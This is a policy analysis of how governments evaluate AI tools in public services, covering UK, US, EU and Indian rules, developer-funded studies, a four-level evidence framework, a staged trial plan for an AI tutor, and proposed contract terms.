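| UK guidance on impact evaluation | Government departments | From the design stage | Measured impact, by experiment where feasible | No legal penalty |
| UK transparency standard | Central government departments | By the end of 2025 for tools identified by March 2025 | A public description of each tool | May come up when officials review AI spending |
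| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies with "high-impact" AI | By April 2026 | Tests, risks and expected benefits | Agency must stop using the tool or get a waiver |
| EU fundamental-rights assessment | Public bodies and some companies that use high-risk AI | Before first use, from December 2027 | Risks to people's rights | Each country sets its own penalties |
| EU post-market monitoring | Companies that supply high-risk AI | For as long as the system is in use, from December 2027 | Performance and compliance | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

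### Britain's guidance on impact evaluation

The first rule in the table is the only one about whether a program worked, and the only one with no penalty. It is set out in *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024), which the consultancy Frontier Economics wrote for the government. The guidance became an annex to the Magenta Book, the Treasury's evaluation manual, in December 2024, according to the Evaluation Task Force's *New Guidance for Evaluating the Impact of AI Tools*.

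Frontier Economics advises evaluators to look first for a way to run an experiment by randomising access, timing or encouragement, as described earlier. It argues that this is easier with AI than with, say, a new building, because a department controls who can log in and when. An experiment needs a clearly defined group of users, clear outcomes, a reasonably stable tool and enough people. Without these, evaluators can use natural experiments or "theory-based" methods, which check whether each expected step between the tool and its outcome happened.

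Two pieces of the advice would have prevented problems with official figures described earlier. One is to document how staff work before they start using the AI, so that nobody has to reconstruct the baseline from memory. The other is to evaluate a tool again if it changes significantly or moves to a new setting. The guidance does not cover tests of a model against technical benchmarks. Frontier Economics considers such tests crucial for showing that a system is effective and safe, but wants broader evidence about the service.

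The weak point in the guidance is the word "proportionate", which means that evaluators should choose the most robust method that suits a program's size, risk and potential for learning. This avoids wasting money on a trial of a tool for six people, but it also lets a reluctant department argue that its program is too small or changing too fast for an experiment. The guidance counters that many AI programs need more evaluation than ordinary programs of similar size because they are untested, and that building the evaluation into the program's design can overcome the problem of rapid change. However, departments don't have to accept this reasoning, and the law doesn't require them to carry out the evaluation.

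The government revised the web edition of the *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* in July 2025 and the whole Magenta Book in May 2026. AI was among six areas of the Magenta Book that changed substantially, according to HM Treasury's *Summary of Magenta Book Updates* (2026).

It is harder to judge whether departments follow the guidance in practice. The cross-government Copilot trial came too early to do so. A fairer test is the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars, a set of pilots that the Government Digital Service (GDS) supported from 2025. GDS's *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026) reports that AI tools in the probation service have summarised over 150,000 meetings and that an NHS fund has supported millions of scans. These figures measure outputs, and the post gives none for the other benefits it attributes to the tools, less paperwork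 and faster results. It lists "difficulties evidencing value early on" among the barriers that teams often met. In the same month, according to an advisory panel meeting summary published by GDS (2026), the government's chief AI officer named impact evaluation as one of the challenges departments were getting help with.

GDS now plans to support a few large programs instead of many small pilots, including a national AI tutoring program for schools. Larger programs could make good evaluation easier. By the sample-size calculation used earlier, a trial may need about 136 schools to detect a gain of 0.2 SD in test scores. A pilot in ten schools is too small for that, but a national program could detect such a gain in its first year. However, the government risks committing to a larger program before it knows whether the smaller ones worked.

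The transparency standard has slightly more force. It requires departments to publish a record of each algorithmic tool they use, but only 33 records were public in January 2025. Officials who review digital spending above certain thresholds now check AI projects for compliance, according to HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025), so they can notice a missing record before the money is spent. The document mentions no similar check that projects have been evaluated.

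### Progress on the Public Accounts Committee's recommendations

In March 2025, the Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* warned that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had no systematic way to gather lessons from AI pilots. An earlier official survey had found that 70% of government bodies were piloting or planning to use AI, so departments risked paying to learn what others had already learned. Uganda had this problem with mobile health pilots, which became so numerous that the government suspended them in 2012, according to CGD.

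The committee welcomed the evaluation guidance but wanted a mechanism for gathering and sharing the results of pilots. The government accepted this and the committee's other recommendations in June 2025. The table shows what happened to the recommendations most relevant to evidence. The first dates come from HM Treasury, and the revised dates come from its *Treasury Minutes Progress Report* of December 2025 and a letter of May 2026, summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026).

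| Recommendation | First date | Revised date |
|---|---|---|
| Gather and share the results of AI pilots | May 2026 | Not covered in the May 2026 letter |
| Identify AI products to expand, and support them | May 2026 | Not covered in the May 2026 letter |
| Measure what outdated IT systems cost | January 2026 | June 2026, then autumn 2026 |
| Track the money for replacing them | January 2026 | May 2026, then autumn 2026 |
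| Publish a plan for buying AI | January 2026 | September 2026 |
| Report on AI progress in departments' annual accounts | June 2026 | December 2026 |

The delays affect more than IT management, because a department that doesn't know what its old system costs to run has no baseline for the saving it expects from a new one. The letter attributed that particular delay to the time it took to find staff and money for the work.

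The two recommendations on pilots may be the most important for judging impact, but their status is unclear. The government does share some material. In December 2025 a minister cited the Exemplars and the AI Knowledge Hub, a central collection of guidance and examples, in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament. GDS also reported in its official progress log that a scheme to lend experts to one of the pilots had produced "reusable lessons". Examples are useful, but the committee had also asked for evaluations, presumably including those of failed pilots.

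As part of its plan for expanding AI products, the department proposed to agree guidance with the Treasury on evaluating impact "consistently and rigorously", so that departments could reliably get funding. That promise would have given the evaluation guidance real force. If a department had to measure impact to get money for the next stage, officials would have a strong reason to set up a comparison group at the start, which a revised manual alone does not give them.

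In 2025 the government also said departments would have to publish metrics at least once a year on service performance, value for money and AI adoption, among other things. Emran Mian (2026), the department's top official, wrote to the committee in July 2026 that detailed performance data would appear once it was "sufficiently mature and consistent across government". Until then, the government would publish more general figures each quarter, and senior officials would review departments' progress every six months.

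That letter was about skills, and its main measure is the share of civil servants in digital jobs, which the government wants to raise from about 5% to 10% by 2030. Mian calls this an outcome, but for people who use public services it is an input. A month before the letter, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had complained that the government's digital plan lacked overall measures of whether it was being delivered.

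Neither committee can make the government act, but both can demand letters from it, question officials in public and publish their findings. The department they were pressing for answers may also no longer exist. Saran (2026), in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*, reported in July that peers were asking a new administration about its decision to disband the department.

### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

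American rules have a tougher sanction, but which programs they cover depends on risk. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a main basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. A tool that helps decide who gets a disability benefit would normally count, but an assistant that drafts officials' emails normally would not, even if a department spends far more on it.

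Agencies have to test a high-impact tool before using it, complete an impact assessment, monitor the tool's performance, train the people who operate it, and give the people it affects a way to appeal. They had a year to put these practices in place. An agency that can't follow them has to stop using the tool, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. Small, time-limited pilots can be exempt under certain conditions.

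The memorandum requires the assessment to cover the tool's expected benefit as well as its risks, but an expected benefit is a forecast. Suppose an agency expects its tool to cut the wait for a decision from 100 days to 80. After a year the wait is 80 days, and monitoring shows that the tool is accurate. If the number of claims fell by a fifth over the same year, the wait might have shortened without any AI. The agency would have met the requirements without finding out whether the tool made a difference.

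The memorandum applies to federal agencies. Colorado's labour department is a state agency, and it ran a randomised test of AI for unemployment claims without any such order.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, sets separate duties for organisations that use an AI system and companies that supply it. Before a public body first uses most kinds of high-risk AI, such as a system that helps decide who gets welfare benefits, Article 27 requires it to describe how and how often it will use the system, who will be affected, what harm they could suffer, and what it will do if that happens. It must then notify the national regulator. Private companies that provide public services have the same duty.

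Article 72 requires suppliers to collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its life, and to check that it still meets the law's requirements, which include accuracy, security and human oversight. This monitoring can detect when a model's predictions get worse, but it would not show whether accurate predictions have any effect. Wisconsin's dropout warnings, for example, were accurate for years, and a supplier monitoring them this way could have kept filing satisfactory reports even though nobody knew whether the warnings helped any pupil to graduate.

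These rules were due to apply from August 2026. After a political agreement on 7 May 2026, the rules for AI used in employment decisions will instead apply from 2 December 2027, according to Foxxe Labs' *Anthropic Commits $200M to AI Labour Market Research*. The law puts employment systems in the same list as welfare benefits and education systems, so the new date should cover welfare and education too.

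Suppliers face large fines, but each country decides how far it can fine its own public authorities. A ministry that neglects its rights assessment might therefore face a much weaker penalty than the company that sold it the system.

The delay gives agencies time to choose comparison offices, though the law doesn't require them to. A benefits agency that has to prepare a rights assessment by late 2027 will already be listing who is affected and how, so it could choose the offices at the same time with little extra effort.

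### India and the Telangana agreement

India has taken a lighter approach. The *AI Governance Guidelines* that its IT ministry published in November 2025 rely mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures, and are mostly about managing risk. They set no penalty for a ministry that says AI reduced tuberculosis treatment failures without publishing a study.

The most promising commitment is by the state of Telangana. J-PAL has signed an agreement to become "the research and evaluation partner for the Government of Telangana's AI work". J-PAL says this is its first agreement devoted to AI. Telangana would be a good place to start, since researchers have already run a randomised trial of monsoon forecasts in its villages.

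J-PAL's one-sentence description does not show how much the agreement will change. The important terms are which programs J-PAL will test, who chooses them, whether the state can delay or block a disappointing result, and whether the state must wait for a result before expanding a program. The last term may matter most. Madhya Pradesh expanded its school ratings even though an excellent trial had found no effect.

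Evaluation partners can also help develop the programs they evaluate. In Tamil Nadu, researchers from the same network are working with the state to develop and evaluate a health-screening tool for older people, using data from 30,000 diagnostic tests. They know the tool in detail, but they also have more reason than outsiders to want it to succeed. A trial designed in advance limits how far their hopes can affect the result.

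### What developers test before release

AI companies publish a good deal of evidence about their models, nearly all of it about what the models can do and what harm they might cause. When a leading developer releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes tests of the model's abilities, behaviour and risks.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, warned that people might rely on the model too much and fail to develop new skills. The trial in Turkish schools showed that this warning was right. But a ministry that had only the system card would not have known how large the risk was or how to reduce it.

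Developers have begun to let outsiders examine more of their work. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups specialise in how AI systems behave and what could go wrong with them. They have no access to a country's exam results or hospital records, so even full access to a developer's work would not tell them whether a public service had improved.

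British law gives the government little power to demand even this safety evidence. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in the country's approach, including legal powers to access models, independent checks on safety claims, and safety evidence before release. None of the ten is about whether AI works in public services. That is reasonable in a report on safety and security, but closing every gap would leave a minister's claim about hours saved or illness prevented as hard to check as before.

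Responsibility may also fall on the wrong organisation. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, though those organisations are often less able to identify risks. It described the law as "patchy and confused", with no single body to co-ordinate regulation.

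### Impact studies that developers pay for

Developers pay for some studies of how AI affects people. The largest commitment is a $200 million fund described in Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund*, published on 22 July 2026. The fund will support large randomised trials, pilots and program evaluations by universities, research institutes and experienced nonprofits, mostly with grants of $5 million to $30 million. Grants of that size would fund about 7 to 40 projects.

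Most of them will probably not test AI in public services, because the fund is mainly about how societies should respond to AI's economic effects, through policies such as retraining, income support and guaranteed jobs. A few of its suggested topics come closer. One is a pilot that would give underserved people AI-enabled legal aid, medical guidance or financial advice and test whether this narrows the gap in access. Another is a "fire drill", in which a state would rapidly expand a promising program for jobseekers to see how well it holds up. This would test for the kind of problem Kenya's contract-teacher program had.

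The fund won't directly support anything below $1 million, because Anthropic found many small grants hard to manage. That excludes some of the best-value research, such as the American college trial that relied on administrative data and cost $159,000. A university could meet the minimum by combining several small trials in one proposal, and Anthropic is open to partners who would expand a set of effective small pilots. But the minimum still favours large institutions. CGD already worries that money for AI trials will go to well-connected senior researchers, while local researchers, who are best placed to work with their own governments, struggle to get any.

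Anthropic and the Gates Foundation have also committed $200 million over four years to programs in health, education and economic mobility. This is separate from the first commitment, which is for the same amount. The total includes staff time and free use of models from Anthropic, and grants from the foundation, which also designs the programs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Gates Foundation are betting $200 million*.

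This partnership pays mainly for building and using AI tools. Most of its planned evaluations test models, such as benchmarks to "ensure AI tools for math tutoring, college advising, and curriculum design are effective". A benchmark can show that a tutor explains fractions correctly, but not whether pupils learn from the explanation. The announcement doesn't mention a trial that will measure outcomes. The closest plan would link American training records to employment data to show which programs improve people's jobs and wages. Linked records would make such studies much cheaper but would not remove selection bias.

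OpenAI has a smaller, $50 million agreement with the same foundation to introduce AI in African clinics. It also funded the first Penda Health study in Nairobi.

Google has joined several impact studies. Besides the maths trial in Sierra Leone, which the education ministry supported, its flood-forecasting team is working with researchers on a randomised evaluation in India. The study combines flood warnings with community outreach and will measure people's behaviour, health and economic wellbeing, according to J-PAL, whose climate fund is paying for it. Outside funding makes the result easier to trust because Google, whose forecasts are being tested, does not decide whether the study continues.

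Cheaper AI could make evaluations harder to fund, as CGD points out. Funders often cap the evaluation budget at a share of the total. With a 5% cap, a £10 million tutoring program can spend up to £500,000 on evaluation. If AI cuts the program's cost to £2 million, the limit falls to £100,000, although the trial needs just as many schools.

### Who controls the data and the results

A company-funded study is more credible if the company can't block its publication. Developers have been fairly clear about whether they can block outside research on safety, but much less clear about research on impact.

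| Arrangement | Published terms |
|---|---|
| METR staff at Anthropic | Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and request delays |
| Anthropic's research fund | Researchers should be willing to share findings publicly at key stages. The agenda doesn't mention ownership of data or approval of papers |
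| Anthropic and the Gates Foundation | Anthropic plans to publish what it learns. The announcement doesn't mention independent publication |
| J-PAL and Telangana | None given in J-PAL's description |

The grant contracts may well settle these points, and many universities refuse money from a funder that wants a veto. But readers of a finished study can't rely on terms they haven't seen.

Restricted access to data can limit research as much as a veto can. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* reports that, in a recent pilot, Anthropic let Stanford, Oxford and METR researchers choose their own questions about how people use its models. Each group studied a sample of about 250,000 conversations, but Anthropic gave them only aggregate findings, to protect users' privacy. Such findings can show that many people ask for help with maths, but not whether those people got better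 at it, because the findings can't be matched to exam results.

Evaluation terms matter most in national rollouts, because a government may have only one chance to create a comparison group. Yet GDS's description of England's planned tutoring program, for example, doesn't include any.

Governments can estimate some effects of AI programs without data from the developer. If an education ministry uses a lottery to choose which schools are offered an AI tutor, it already holds the list of chosen schools and the exam results of every school in the draw, which are what it needs to estimate the effect of the offer. The developer's usage logs would help to explain the result, for example by showing that pupils stopped using the tutor after a month, but the ministry could calculate and publish the effect without them.

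## What evaluation to require before scaling

A government that wants more than a risk assessment can use an existing standard. J-PAL, the Center for Global Development and the Agency Fund, which supports nonprofits that build AI tools, proposed one in April 2025. *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, by Abrol, Chia and colleagues, divides evaluation into four levels: the model, the product, its users, and the outcomes it should improve. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) adds a minimum check for each level.

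### Four levels of evidence

The table applies the four levels to an AI tutor.

| Level | What evaluators measure | Minimum check | What a pass permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether replies are correct, suitable and safe | Experts review replies to 30–50 typical questions, with pass marks set in advance and at least one safety measure | A small, supervised pilot |
| Product | Whether pupils start using the tutor and keep using it | Logs of first and repeated use, and tests of improvements | Wider use within the pilot |
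| User | Whether pupils think, feel or work differently | One measure of behaviour, a short survey, an outside check and an early warning of harm | An impact trial |
| Outcome | Whether pupils learn more than they would have without it | A large enough comparison group, one fixed version or a few, and cost data | Expansion |

The last column is a synthesis, because Abrol and colleagues don't say how many people may use a tool after it passes each level. They do put the levels in order and advise funders not to demand an impact trial too early.

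At the first level, experts write ideal answers to typical questions, and evaluators score the AI's replies against them. Abrol and colleagues give the example of a helpline for pregnant women. When a woman reports a headache, vomiting and blurred vision, the AI connects her to a nurse, and its reply scores 93%. When another woman says her mother-in-law is angry with her, the AI's brusque reply scores 67%. Swapping the two scores would leave the average unchanged, but the helpline might then miss an emergency, so safety needs its own pass mark.

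Fifty test questions are enough to start a small pilot but too few to rule out rare mistakes. If an AI gives no dangerous replies to 50 questions, the true rate could still be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence. A clean result on 300 questions would lower that limit to 1%. The ministry should also run some tests itself, in its own languages and on the devices its pupils have. Developers test their tools in controlled settings with the best digital infrastructure, according to *What we heard—and learned—at the India AI Impact Summit* (Lorvo, 2026).

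At the second and third levels, the result depends heavily on what evaluators count. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes a two-year randomised trial of Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the learning website Khan Academy, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. About 96% of pupils tried the tutor, so it would have passed a test of first use. But the median pupil messaged it on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

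The program raised maths scores by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, which is similar to the gain from Khan Academy's exercises without AI. A ministry that compared the tutor only with ordinary lessons might therefore pay for AI when the exercises produced most of the gain.

Good results at the first three levels justify a trial but can't replace one. FarmerChat, an AI adviser from the nonprofit Digital Green, already serves about 1.6 million farmers in six countries, according to the Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*. About seven in ten users surveyed in Kenya said they had acted on its advice, which gave Digital Green the confidence to begin randomised trials. The results will come long after the tool has spread. The Brazilian state of Espírito Santo followed a safer order with Letrus, an AI essay-marking tool. It ran a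 randomised evaluation alongside its pilot and expanded the tool statewide only after seeing good results.

Small teams often take the levels out of order. For *How AI evaluation works in practice*, Fuletra and You (2026) interviewed organisations that build AI for health, justice and public services, and found that they start with whatever could most easily make the project fail. RightWalk Foundation, for example, first checked whether an AI agent helped people use a government apprenticeship website, and left choosing the most cost-effective model until later. This order is sensible for a prototype with a few dozen users, as long as basic safety checks come first, but it does not justify a national rollout without evidence at the fourth level.

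### Process evaluation

The first three levels focus on the tool and its user, but whether a program works can also depend on other people and systems. IDinsight's *Bringing implementation science to AI* describes three such situations. The user may not be the person the program is supposed to help, as when a midwife uses an AI tool to identify high-risk pregnancies. The tool may change the work of people who don't use it, such as teachers who put less effort into a topic because they think the AI tutor covers it. Or the tool may depend on other systems, such as patient records that it can't update.

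Even if the midwife's tool is accurate and she follows its advice perfectly, mothers might still die because they have no transport or the hospital has no free beds. A process evaluation would look for these obstacles. Evaluators write down what each person must do for the program to work, then use records, observation and interviews to find out whether people do it. Evaluators also check whether the tool suits existing routines, whether schools or clinics have the time and electricity for it, and whether the program could continue after outside support ends.

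Health programs learned to do this from experience. Oral rehydration therapy, a cheap mixture of salt, sugar and water for people with diarrhoea, spread slowly although it worked. According to a review cited by IDinsight, this was because doctors preferred drips, mothers wanted to stop the diarrhoea first, distribution was weak and political commitment was lacking. The therapy succeeded after programs trained mothers and community health workers to prepare it themselves.

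IDinsight wants satisfactory implementation to be an explicit condition for starting an impact trial. This would save money and stop evaluators from blaming the AI for a delivery failure. But a ministry that fears a bad result could keep postponing the trial by saying that implementation isn't ready, so the condition needs a deadline. The ministry should also fix problems only in ways it could afford at full scale. A process evaluation has no comparison group, so a program can pass it and still achieve nothing, as Madhya Pradesh's school ratings did.

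### An AI tutor, from 20 schools to a whole country

Greece is testing ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's education version of ChatGPT, in 20 schools. They are mostly model and experimental schools, plus six that opened recently in partnership with the Onassis Foundation, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. *Πρωτιά της Ελλάδας στην Ευρώπη για τη χρήση AI από νέους* (2026), in the Cypriot newspaper Politis, reported that the pilot was still under way in July 2026. A task force that includes the education ministry oversees it, and the plan is to expand across the school system "following successful outcomes", according to OpenAI. The decision to expand will depend on what counts as success and on whether results from these schools apply to ordinary ones.

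England is moving faster. The UK government's *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools* set out a plan in April 2026 to pay up to eight suppliers £300,000 each, begin testing in schools that summer, and make successful tools available nationally from 2027. The tutors could help up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year. The suppliers themselves will report on the pilot's impact when it ends. The government also has up to £23 million for testing AI and other education technology in schools, which could pay for independent evaluators.

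The plan below is for a ministry in this position. Its levels, early warning of harm, fixed version and process evaluation come from the published proposals. The stages, numbers and stopping rules are illustrative, and a ministry would have to adapt them to its own schools and costs.

| Stage | Evidence needed | What a pass permits |
|---|---|---|
| Before any school uses the tutor | Teachers mark its replies to 500 realistic questions. It gives no dangerous reply to the 300 that test safety | Supervised use in 20 schools |
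| 20 schools, one term | Half the pupils still work through problems with it in week 10. Teachers can run the lessons without outside help. Scores on tests without AI show no large fall | A trial |
| 160 schools, one school year | Pupils gain enough on an ordinary exam, without AI, to justify the cost. The weakest third do not lose | Expansion to more schools, in random order |
| Whole country | Yearly comparisons with schools still waiting, and later with a small group that goes without | Renewal of the contract |

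The second stage can't show whether pupils learn more. With 10 schools using the tutor and 10 not, 40 pupils tested at each and the same assumptions as in the earlier sample-size calculation, the pilot could reliably detect only gains of at least about 0.52 SD, which is twice the gain in the Sierra Leone trial. Its test results therefore can't justify dropping the tutor if they show "no significant effect", or buying it for the whole country if the average gain looks promising.

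The earlier calculation showed that a trial would need 136 schools to detect a gain of 0.2 SD, but Khanmigo's effect was less than half that size. If pupils' previous scores explain 70% of the variation in their final scores, both within and between schools, adjusting for them cuts the number of schools needed by 70%, and about 160 would be enough to detect 0.1 SD. The ministry should choose the schools at random from its national list and deliver the program as it would nationwide.

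#### Harms to measure

Pupils may come to depend on the tutor, so they have to take the main test without it. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, an earlier Stanford review (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), found that AI improved pupils' work while they had access to it, but results were mixed when they worked alone. The effects on inequality and on pupils' emotional and social development were largely unexamined. An average can also hide harm to particular groups, a risk that experts stressed in the Center for Global Development's *The London Convening*.

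The evaluators should report results separately for weaker pupils, girls and boys, and pupils with disabilities. They should survey pupils about stress and confidence, and check scores in other subjects in case the AI tutor takes time from them. Trained staff should read a random sample of conversations, including ones the software did not flag, to look for false answers and for pupils who asked for help and did not get it.

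A pilot is too small to find rare harms. If 3,000 pupils in the 20 schools use the tutor and none comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000. Among 450,000 pupils, that would be 450 children, so monitoring has to continue after the trial.

#### When to stop

The ministry should pause the tutor everywhere if it gives a pupil dangerous advice or fails to alert staff when a pupil is at risk, and restart it only after someone independent has checked the repair. The ministry also needs to decide before the trial what learning gain would justify the cost, say 0.05 SD.

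| Result (95% confidence interval) | Decision |
|---|---|
| 0.15 SD gain (0.08 to 0.22) | Expand, because even the lowest plausible gain is worth the cost |
| 0.06 SD gain (−0.01 to 0.13) | Continue the trial for another year without expanding |
| 0.03 SD loss (−0.10 to 0.04) | Stop, because even the highest plausible gain is too small |

The middle case will probably cause the most argument, since supporters will point to the gain and critics to the interval. A ministry could reasonably expand in that case if the tutor is very cheap and easy to withdraw, but it should write that exception into the plan before anyone knows the result.

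#### When to test again

Each new model should be tested on the same teacher-marked questions, then compared with the old version in randomly chosen schools. England is developing national benchmarks to assess new models quickly, which would cover the first step.

IDinsight recommends a full new trial after substantial changes. The ministry could require one if the program moves to a new subject or age group, classrooms lose their trained helper, regular use falls by a third, or the share of comparison pupils who use other chatbots rises by 20 percentage points.

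### When a trial pays for itself

Suppose a national rollout of an AI tutor costs £100 million. The tutor would bring benefits worth £200 million if it works and none if it doesn't, and officials think it has a 60% chance of working. A £5 million trial would show whether it works, and the ministry would go ahead only if it did.

scale now: 0.6 × 200 − 100 = £20 million

test first: 0.6 × (200 − 100) − 5 = £55 million

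Testing costs £5 million and gives the ministry a 40% chance of avoiding a £100 million mistake, an expected saving of £40 million. Testing first is therefore worth £35 million more than scaling immediately, and waiting is the right choice unless the delay costs more than that.

The cost of delay depends on how long the tutor would stay useful. If something better will replace it in five years and its benefits are spread evenly over that time, each year of waiting loses £40 million if the tutor works. Since the chance that it works is 60%, the expected loss is £24 million a year. At that rate, the trial is worthwhile if it delays the rollout by less than about 17 months. A trial lasting one school year fits within that limit, unless it starts a year late because nobody recruited schools.

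Real trials sometimes give the wrong answer. If this trial has an 80% chance of detecting a tutor that works and a 2.5% chance of approving a useless one, testing first is worth £42 million, compared with £55 million for a perfect trial. That is still more than twice the value of scaling now. The case for testing is stronger if a bad tutor would do harm as well as waste money. If a failed tutor did £50 million of harm, scaling now would be worth nothing on average, while testing first with a perfect trial would still be worth £55 million.

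### Thirteen trials of American federal programs

The people who estimate a program's chance of success are often the ones who want it, so it helps to start from the record of other programs. According to Straight Talk on Evidence, the US government has commissioned 13 large randomised trials of entire programs authorised by Congress, with final reports from 1996 onwards. The programs included preschool education, job training, after-school clubs and private school vouchers. Eleven of the trials found either no significant benefit on the main outcomes or small benefits that soon faded.

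The Teacher Incentive Fund, a typical example, gave school districts $1.8 billion to pay bonuses to successful teachers and heads, but a trial in 138 schools found no significant effect on reading or maths after four years. The clearest success was National Guard Youth ChalleNGe, a residential program for young people who had dropped out of high school, which raised earnings by 20% in the third year. A job-training program for adults also raised earnings by 5% to 10%, though the effect was not significant in every year.

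Two successes in 13 is a rate of 15%, or 8% counting only the clear one. The table shows how different chances of success would affect the £100 million rollout, excluding any cost of delay.

| Chance that it works | Scale now | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 13 | −£85 million | £3 million |
| 2 in 13 | −£69 million | £10 million |
| 24% | −£52 million | £19 million |
| 60% | £20 million | £55 million |
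| 98% | £96 million | £93 million |

At the historical rates, scaling without a trial would be a very bad bet, but testing would be worth the money because one success would pay for several failed trials. A trial is worth its cost unless officials are more than 95% or less than 5% sure that the program works.

The 24% row shows how much passing a pilot should change the odds that the tutor works. Suppose the tutor starts with a 15% chance of working, and that 90% of effective tutors and 50% of ineffective ones pass the pilot. Passing raises the chance to 24%. To justify a national rollout, a pilot must be much harder for ineffective tutors to pass.

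The federal record is only a rough guide to AI. It covers only 13 programs, and they weren't chosen at random. Straight Talk on Evidence also warns against concluding that nothing in the 11 programs worked. Most of them funded many different local projects, so the average result may have hidden good preschools, for example, among bad ones. An AI tutor is more uniform, so its average might hide less, but schools will still use it very differently.

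Direct evidence on AI in schools is growing but still thin. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 papers with causal evidence in November, up from 20 in March. Only five of the new studies of tools for pupils took place in American schools. Until there are more studies, a ministry that assumes its program has a 60% chance of success should have to explain why it is so much more promising than the federal programs.

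### Objections to requiring a trial

Some trials are fast enough for AI, though many people in the field consider them too slow. The Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter* describes a ten-week trial that randomised 464 teachers in 108 English schools. Teachers with Aila, an AI lesson planner, spent 49 minutes less a week on planning than those without it, even though the comparison group could use other AI tools. The teachers recorded their time in weekly diaries, so the result depends on self-reports.

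Learning takes longer to measure than planning time, and trials are too slow to repeat for every new model. The organisations that Fuletra and You interviewed mostly rely on early signs, such as whether patients take their medicine. The Center for Global Development cautions in its playbook that no single early measure reliably predicts long-term outcomes, and suggests combining several into an index. An index still needs an initial trial to validate it, but it can make later trials less frequent.

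Withholding a tool for a trial is unethical only if officials already know that the tool is useful. They can't assume that it is, because in the Turkish maths trial the pupils who got GPT Base did worst in the exam. Comparison schools should keep all their usual help, and an independent panel should be able to end the trial early if one group is clearly doing better. Where strong evidence already shows that a tool saves lives, the government should provide it and test different versions, or randomise the order of rollout if it can't reach everyone at once.

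Small tools often don't justify the cost of a trial, and the British guidance by Frontier Economics allows for this. For a £200,000 tool with a 40% chance of failing, even perfect information is worth at most £80,000, so a £150,000 trial would waste money. But if 100 councils each buy the same tool, the information is worth up to £8 million, and they should share one trial. Price is also a poor measure of risk, because a cheap tool that helps decide who gets benefits can do more damage than an expensive one that drafts emails.

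The hardest objection to answer is that officials and companies will not publish failures. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) promised to publish research on how ChatGPT affects more than 20,000 students in Estonia. The "concrete signals of positive impact" it listed from other countries were mostly numbers of users and trained teachers, and survey answers such as Slovak educators' estimate that they save about five hours a week. Favorable figures like these are always available early, whereas exam results come later, and no one has an obvious reason to publicize them if they are disappointing.

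The best remedy is to commit to an evaluation before anyone knows the result. Accelerate, an American organisation that funds education research, paid for independent studies of AI tools used by about 21,000 students in 14 states. In *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026), Accelerate promises to summarise every study, whether its findings are encouraging, disappointing or inconclusive, and reports that each school district and supplier agreed to be measured before knowing the results. The studies compare users with similar non-users instead of assigning the tools at random, and companies that expected to fail may have declined to take part, but the agreements show that some suppliers will accept an independent test on these terms.

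Officials can get around a commitment to publish by never starting a trial. A finance ministry could deal with that by refusing to pay for national expansion without a trial.

### Terms for a contract

Of the terms below, the independent evaluator and the version log come from the four-level framework and its playbook. The others are meant to address problems with official figures. The time limits are suggestions.

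| Term | What the AI company agrees to | What the government agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| Registered plan | Accept the main outcome and the stopping rule before the trial | Publish the plan, including the smallest gain that would justify expansion, before choosing schools |
| Independent evaluator | Give the evaluator access to the product, with no say in who is appointed | Appoint the evaluator openly and pay the same fee whatever the result |
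| Data access | Supply usage logs that the evaluator can securely match to outcomes | Supply outcome records for everyone in both groups, including people who never used the tool |
| Version log | Record every change to the model, instructions and filters, and keep the old version available for a term | Record changes in training, staffing, equipment and lesson time |
| Unrestricted publication | Take up to 30 days to correct facts and protect personal data or security, with no right to veto or delay | Accept the same limits, and publish the full results before deciding whether to expand |
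| Counts of harm | Report every known harmful reply and every wrongly blocked request | Pay for checks of a random sample, and publish how many people the system harmed or wrongly refused, and how many got redress |

The last term matters most for tools that decide who gets money or services. For these tools, the random sample has to include people who never complained. For an AI tutor, the equivalent is a pupil who asks a reasonable question about, say, a war or a disease and gets no answer because a safety filter blocks it.

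A government could hold back part of the company's fee until the evaluator receives the logs. It should not make the fee depend on a good result, because that would give the company a reason to influence the trial.

A company that wants a national contract will accept terms that it might refuse once every school depends on its product. England still has that leverage. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*, the current contracts cover only research and development, and the government would buy the AI tutors through a separate process. The government could require an independent trial and free publication as conditions of that purchase.
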